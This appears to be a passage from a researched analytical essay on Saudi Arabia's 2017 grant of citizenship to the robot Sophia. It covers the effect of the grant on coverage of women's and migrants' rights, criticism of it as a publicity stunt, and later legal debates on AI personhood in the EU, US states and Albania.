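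Because people wrote most of Sophia's lines, this promise was about what Hanson Robotics would have the robot say. A robot could perhaps have said things in Riyadh that would have put a Saudi activist in prison, but Fernandes found no report that Sophia had returned to Saudi Arabia. When Fernandes asked Goertzel in 2019 how the company planned to speak about women's rights in the region, he replied, "Yea, I don't know about that."

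The statement changed the news coverage. In Fernandes's sample, articles from the first month were about the citizenship itself. In later articles, 59% of the coded text on these two subjects was about Sophia speaking up for Saudi women.

### Fernandes on women's rights before and after the grant

Fernandes wanted to know whether Sophia really had more rights than Saudi women, and whether the grant had helped change women's rights. She collected news articles in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, including English-language reports from Saudi Arabia, and added Saudi laws and reports by international organisations. She sorted the material into three periods: from King Salman's accession in 2015 to the grant, the month after the grant, and from then until early 2020. She used text-analysis software to label passages by subject, such as guardianship, driving or dress.

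Her sample included 21 articles about Sophia's citizenship. She classed 19 as neutral in tone, two as critical and none as favourable. All but two of the 21 mentioned the rights of Saudi women. By contrast, none of the sample's articles about Saudi women's rights mentioned Sophia, even those published around the time of the grant.

She found that most of the changes took effect after Sophia arrived, but that reform had begun earlier, so she rejected the idea that the robot had triggered them all. She still thought it most plausible that the government had honoured a female-looking robot to prepare conservative Saudis for more equality between men and women. She based this on Hanson's suggestion to that effect and on Vision 2030, which combines promises to women with praise for tradition.

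That conclusion goes further than her evidence. Hanson's suggestion was admittedly a guess, and Vision 2030 does not mention robot citizenship. The government had published the plan in 2016 and announced the end of the driving ban before the conference, so later reforms can be explained without the robot. Her own finding that reports on women's rights ignored Sophia also counts against a connection. There is no good evidence that the grant sped up or slowed the reforms.

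### What has changed since 2017

Saudi women have been able to drive legally since June 2018. Fernandes reported in 2020 that guardians could still object, and that the few driving schools for women charged more than those for men. Around the time the ban ended, the authorities arrested women who had campaigned for reforms, and some of the women later said they had been tortured and sexually harassed in detention.

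Guardianship is weaker than in 2017 but still exists. Since 2019, women over 21 have been able to apply for a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's permission, though Human Rights Watch warned that guardians might still ask a court to stop them. Before that change, a guardian could issue or withdraw a travel permit on his phone using Absher, a government app that Abdelmoez's *Good Tidings for Saudi Women?* discusses. Marriage has changed less, as the kingdom's first Personal Status Law, from 2022, kept the requirement that a male guardian conclude a woman's marriage contract. In 2019, the government had again told the UN Human Rights Council that it would abolish guardianship altogether.

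The dress code for women has also loosened. In 2018 the crown prince said its restrictions would ease, and the government curbed the religious police.

Saudi mothers have gained much less. When Alsabeehg described the nationality law in July 2022, their children by foreign fathers still had to apply for citizenship at 18, and no later reform of that rule has been found. Only foreign wives, not foreign husbands, could obtain citizenship through a Saudi spouse.

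Most migrants also remain excluded from citizenship. In 2019 Saudi media reported that the kingdom had naturalised 50,000 displaced people and their families on humanitarian grounds. That is far more than the group of experts and clerics to whom the King granted citizenship in 2021, but still few compared with a migrant population of over 12 million. Alsabeehg found no figures to suggest that long residence improves a migrant's chances of a royal grant.

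The largest changes the government has announced are to kafala, and their effect is the most disputed. Reforms in March 2021 let some workers change jobs without their employer's consent in narrow circumstances, and let workers request an exit permit themselves. Human Rights Watch criticised the government for excluding domestic workers and farm workers, who are among the most vulnerable to abuse.

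In June 2025 Saudi Arabia announced that it would abolish kafala and replace it with a system based on employment contracts. By October, some news sites were reporting that it had already done so. ProPakistani's *Saudi Arabia Officially Ends Kafala System After 50 Years* (2025) reported that foreign workers could now change jobs without permission and leave the country without an exit visa. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia Announces the Abolition of the Kafala System* (2025) was more cautious, because the kingdom had made similar promises before and done little to keep them. ADHRB put the number of migrants at 13 million, or 42% of the population.

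On 29 April 2026, UN experts on slavery, migration and trafficking urged Saudi Arabia to "effectively abolish" kafala, and said that abuses including wage theft, violence, confiscation of documents and unexplained deaths had continued. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Experts Sound Alarm Over Saudi Arabia's Abusive Labor Governance System* (2026), which describes a system that still ties workers' residence and work permits to their sponsors. The organisation also found conditions amounting to forced labour on projects connected to the Public Investment Fund, which hosted the conference where Sophia became a citizen.

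Saudi officials defend the reforms and dismiss such reports because the victims are anonymous. That objection is weak, because workers have reason to stay anonymous when their employers can threaten their right to stay in the country. African trade unions have filed a complaint against Saudi Arabia with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. In March 2026, Saudi Arabia asked for the case to be closed, and the agency's Governing Body postponed its review of that request until November.

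## The publicity-stunt criticism and whether the grant set a precedent

Some critics who called the grant a publicity stunt meant only that Saudi Arabia used it to promote the Riyadh conference and Neom. Others also thought it misled the public about artificial intelligence or trivialized citizenship and human rights. Each of these criticisms needs separate evidence, because a government can promote a building project without harming anyone.

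### Promotion for Neom and for robots

The grant's promotional motive is hardly in dispute, since al-Qahtani himself tied it to Neom. *Saudi Arabia's robot citizen is eroding human rights*, a 2018 essay in Quartz, called the grant a "cheap—albeit highly effective—publicity stunt". The grant drew attention, but no evidence has emerged that it brought Neom any money.

The criticism that the grant was a publicity stunt is mild on its own. Governments often grant citizenship partly for publicity, for instance to athletes before a tournament, and those athletes still become citizens.

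The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh think the promotion went well beyond Saudi Arabia. *The political choreography of the Sophia robot* (2021) uses media material from Sophia's world tour to examine how the robot moved and performed, as well as what it said. They use "political choreography" to mean arranging such performances to advance political interests. In their view, Sophia's appearances served both technology companies that wanted a market for social robots and the governments that promoted those companies.

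They argue that the debate on robot rights misses this because it treats the grant as a statement about the status of robots. In their view, anyone who asks whether Sophia deserves citizenship has let the performance set the topic and is no longer asking who gained from it.

Sophia's high appearance fees and Hanson Robotics's hopes for Neom support the publicity-stunt criticism. David Hanson's claim that the grant surprised him fits it less well, but the company and the Saudi government could each have used the robot for their own purposes without coordinating. The grant could be legally valid even if it was good business for the company.

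### Whether it misled the public

The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017) reported that some experts considered this approach to robot rights "actively damaging" to public understanding of technology. The Quartz essay argued that the grant added to the hype about AI, which would lead to bad policies at a time when real systems were already showing racism and sexism. In The Conversation's *An AI professor explains three concerns about granting citizenship to robot Sophia*, Abbass called the grant "a declaration of trust" in a technology that had not yet earned it.

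The grant plausibly misled people. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that people attribute emotions and a moral sense to machines with eyes, voices or names. Sophia had all three, and the title of citizen probably strengthened the impression. But nobody has measured how much the grant changed people's beliefs, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of Hanson calling Sophia "basically alive".

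The Quartz essay weakens its case by adding that "we all see through the publicity stunt". If everyone saw through it, it can't have misled many people about citizenship, although some could have dismissed the citizenship as a stunt and still overestimated the robot.

The evidence that the grant misled people about the law is much better. Pagallo and Jaynes both treated Sophia as a real citizen. The political scientist Roland Benedikter went further and called the case the first "(indirect) U.N. robot citizenship", although the United Nations does not grant citizenship. The Quartz essay also assumed that Sophia had the same rights as other Saudis. These writers knew that Sophia was a limited machine, and several were attacking the grant, but they still accepted the announcement as true.

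### A citizen one can buy

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, made the best-known objection. She told The Verge that the grant was "obviously bullshit" and was about "having a supposed equal you can turn on and off". She asked how it would affect people to think that "you can have a citizen that you can buy".

Citizens are supposed to be equals whom nobody may own, but Sophia had an owner and an off switch. Bryson worries that people who get used to calling such a thing a citizen will expect citizenship to mean less for humans. She would have opposed the grant even if Sophia had been conscious. She thinks engineers have no need to create that problem when they can build a robot that is not conscious, and that giving robots rights degrades the rights of living people.

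The Quartz essay argued that nobody treated Sophia as a fellow citizen, and that people who can switch off their compassion for one citizen "might get in the habit" of doing the same to others. Kant similarly argued that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other, and the robot ethicist Kate Darling has used his argument to support legal protection for social robots. The Quartz essay starts from the same premise but recommends not calling robots citizens.

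There is little evidence for the prediction. Few people ever interacted with Sophia, and those who felt no compassion for it may not have been suppressing any. Bryson's objection is stronger because it does not depend on a change in behaviour. It applies even if the citizenship was only a title, as does the complaint about whom the Saudi state chose to honour.

The Verge also reports that Bryson saw a link between a lack of respect for human rights and an interest in robot rights. Saudi Arabia alone is not enough evidence of such a link, and the European Parliament, which is not known for disregarding human rights, had discussed a legal status for robots a few months earlier.

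### What a survey found about robot nationality

If the grant had made robot citizens seem normal, surveys might show it. For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Gabriel Lima and colleagues recruited 1,270 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated their agreement with statements about 11 possible rights for future AI systems or robots. The researchers scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement.

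The researchers included a right to a nationality because of Sophia. Participants generally opposed it, giving it an average score of −0.807. The rights to hold assets and to life scored even lower. Only protection from cruel treatment and punishment had a positive score, of 0.171.

Participants then spent a little over a minute and a half on average reading a few cards about legal personhood, and rated the rights again. Some cards explained that companies and a river in New Zealand already hold rights. The average rating for nationality rose to −0.513, which still indicates disagreement. Examples of non-human rights holders changed opinions the most. However, every participant read one set of cards, so the survey cannot show how much the answers would have changed without them. A repeat survey of 164 people who matched the American population more closely produced a similar ranking of the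 rights.

In the survey, which was conducted after the grant, most respondents rejected the idea of a robot with a nationality. The results do not measure Sophia's effect, because all the respondents lived in the United States and there are no answers from before October 2017 for comparison.

### Benedikter and Calo on how to respond

In April 2018, the online magazine Cato Unbound published an exchange about Sophia, which Benedikter opened with *Citizen Robot*. He accepted that Sophia was closer to "an advertising hoax" than to an autonomous intelligence, but still thought the grant was dangerous.

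He argued that open societies rest on humans using machines, while citizenship makes a machine in principle equal to humans before the law. Even a symbolic grant therefore "blurs fundamental boundaries" and weakens the priority of human rights. He thought democracies had the most to lose because each citizen has one vote, so the number of citizens matters, whereas an autocrat can add any number of citizens without losing power.

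He predicted that the Saudi precedent would soon force open societies to make rules on citizenship for robots. He wanted them to prepare by setting up research institutes, cooperating internationally and limiting the influence of companies such as Hanson Robotics. He also criticised the United Nations for its passivity, though it had by then given Sophia a title of its own.

Benedikter does not explain how a Saudi announcement would force other countries to do anything. Chesterman thinks other states would probably recognise legal personality that one state had given to an AI system, so a substantive grant might have caused problems abroad. But Saudi Arabia never defined Sophia's status, so a foreign court could hardly have recognised it.

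Calo replied in Cato Unbound that the wisest response was to "note the ugly irony and move on". He agreed that it was wrong to pretend a puppet was a citizen and that reasonable people should frown on it, but he disagreed that liberal states should answer with their own theory of robot rights.

He gave two main reasons for not spending effort on the subject. He thought AI matching all aspects of human cognition was "somewhere between a century and infinity away", and in a footnote he compared disagreement on this point to disagreement about climate change. An Australian expert had told him that robots were "about as smart as insects". He also argued that other problems were more urgent, because robots were already killing people on the road and from the air, and algorithms were making more and more decisions about people's lives and liberty.

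The forecast has held up poorly. Eight years later, language models write essays and hold long conversations on almost any subject. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. Inner experience differs from human-level cognition, but it arguably matters more for rights.

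Calo's point about priorities does not depend on the forecast. If lawmakers' time is limited, any hour they spend on whether a robot may marry is taken from problems such as a faulty sentencing algorithm. His judgement of Sophia also stands, because later progress elsewhere does not change the fact that the 2017 machine was a puppet. But he needed the forecast to justify leaving the wider subject alone. Calo thought artificial people would require a legal overhaul, which is a reason to start early if they may arrive within decades.

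In *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* (2021), Jesse de Pagter argues for debating the standing of robots early. He draws on a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980: by the time people discover a technology's harmful effects, it is often so embedded in society that they can barely control it. De Pagter therefore thinks speculative debate is useful, because it helps governments work out what they may have to govern. He wants the debate to stay connected to engineering, which would mean paying little attention to Sophia. Governments could follow both Calo's advice on Sophia and de Pagter's on the wider subject.

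### Whether law followed

Ten days after the Riyadh announcement, a Tokyo district gave a special residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a text-only chatbot on the messaging app LINE that played a seven-year-old boy. The district wanted to make local government more familiar and to hear more from its residents, according to *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017).

The World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017) presented the chatbot Mirai as joining Sophia in gaining a status once reserved for living beings. Both grants were mostly symbolic, but they came only ten days apart. That left very little time to copy the idea and build a chatbot, so the Japanese district that granted Mirai residence had probably planned the scheme already. A certificate for a character that exists only in a messaging app is also weak evidence of how Japanese residence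 law works.

The European debate on electronic personality began before Sophia went to Riyadh. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Mady Delvaux, who wrote the report behind the resolution, compared this to the status of companies and said it was "not for tomorrow". The proposal was meant to settle who pays for damage and did not include citizenship.

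The proposal also met early opposition. In May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned of "an unacceptable risk of moral hazard", meaning that manufacturers would take less care if the robot bore the liability. In Chesterman's example, the manufacturer of a self-driving car that is its own legal person could tell a crash victim to claim from the car, which owns nothing. Bryson had raised the same objection, telling The Verge that firms would "pass off both legal and tax liability" to synthetic entities. In an open letter, 156 AI experts in 14 European countries also rejected the proposal.

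*Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025), by Federico Pizzetti of the University of Milan, describes what happened next. A Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that even harm from fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons are responsible for. In October 2020, the Parliament reversed its position and declared that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats them as products. A proposed directive on AI liability would have done the same, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

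Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. North Dakota passed such a law in 2023, after Idaho and before Utah. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee and counts related bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was still in a House committee that month, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient".

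None of the reported motives concerns Saudi Arabia. The sponsor of the Ohio bill appealed to the belief that God made humans in his image. In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than "a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*. Other sponsors worried about child safety or about companies blaming their software for accidents. A Washington State bill, which lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects, followed a local vote to give legal rights to a river.

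Critics object that these laws settle the question for good. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, points out that none has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review the science. He would accept a ban that lawmakers had to renew after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that campaigns for the legal rights of animals, has challenged Utah's law in court.

As Benedikter predicted, some democracies soon made rules about the status of AI, but they have mostly used them to deny it a status, and for their own reasons. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV also cautioned against giving AI legal personhood or rights (Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, 2026).

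The closest later parallel is in Albania, which in September 2025 presented an AI system called Diella as its minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella started as a chatbot on the government's online services portal, running on language models from OpenAI. It appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Pizzetti discusses it directly after Sophia.

The Albanian constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which means they must be citizens and at least 18 years old. Since nobody has made Diella a citizen, it is more natural to conclude that Diella is not really a minister than that the appointment made it a citizen and a legal person. The argument that it did resembles the one for Sophia's legal personhood and has the same weakness. The presidential decree appointing the government also supports this reading, since Pizzetti writes that it leaves full political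 and legal responsibility for the virtual minister with the prime minister, Edi Rama. Nobody has found a decree that assigns responsibility for Sophia.

### The case in recent scholarship

Pizzetti calls Sophia's citizenship "largely symbolic rather than legally relevant". He writes that one could have seen it, by the same inference from citizenship to personhood, as one of the first times an artificial entity was recognized as a legal subject. But he concludes that Sophia and Diella "remained isolated cases", and the later laws in Europe and the United States support this conclusion.

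Chesterman groups Sophia with Shibuya Mirai and the European Parliament's resolution, and calls them "publicity stunts rather than jurisprudential revolutions". That is unfair to the resolution, which a parliamentary committee had worked on and which addressed a real liability problem. He also says the three gestures signalled "growing unease with human exclusivity" in the law. This is doubtful, since the Saudi government wanted investors for Neom and the Tokyo district behind Shibuya Mirai wanted to hear from its residents.

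Chesterman and Pizzetti draw different conclusions about what the law should do now. Chesterman holds that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He would rather strengthen existing rules, for instance by requiring companies to keep their code traceable and to set money aside for possible harm. Pizzetti also wants to reserve full personhood and its dignity for humans, but he thinks the category of "product" may become too narrow for highly autonomous systems. He proposes an intermediate status, "legal agentivity", which would recognise that such a system can act in legal transactions while it remains a product. Like Pagallo's similar concept of legal agenthood, this status would be of little use for a robot that mostly followed a script.
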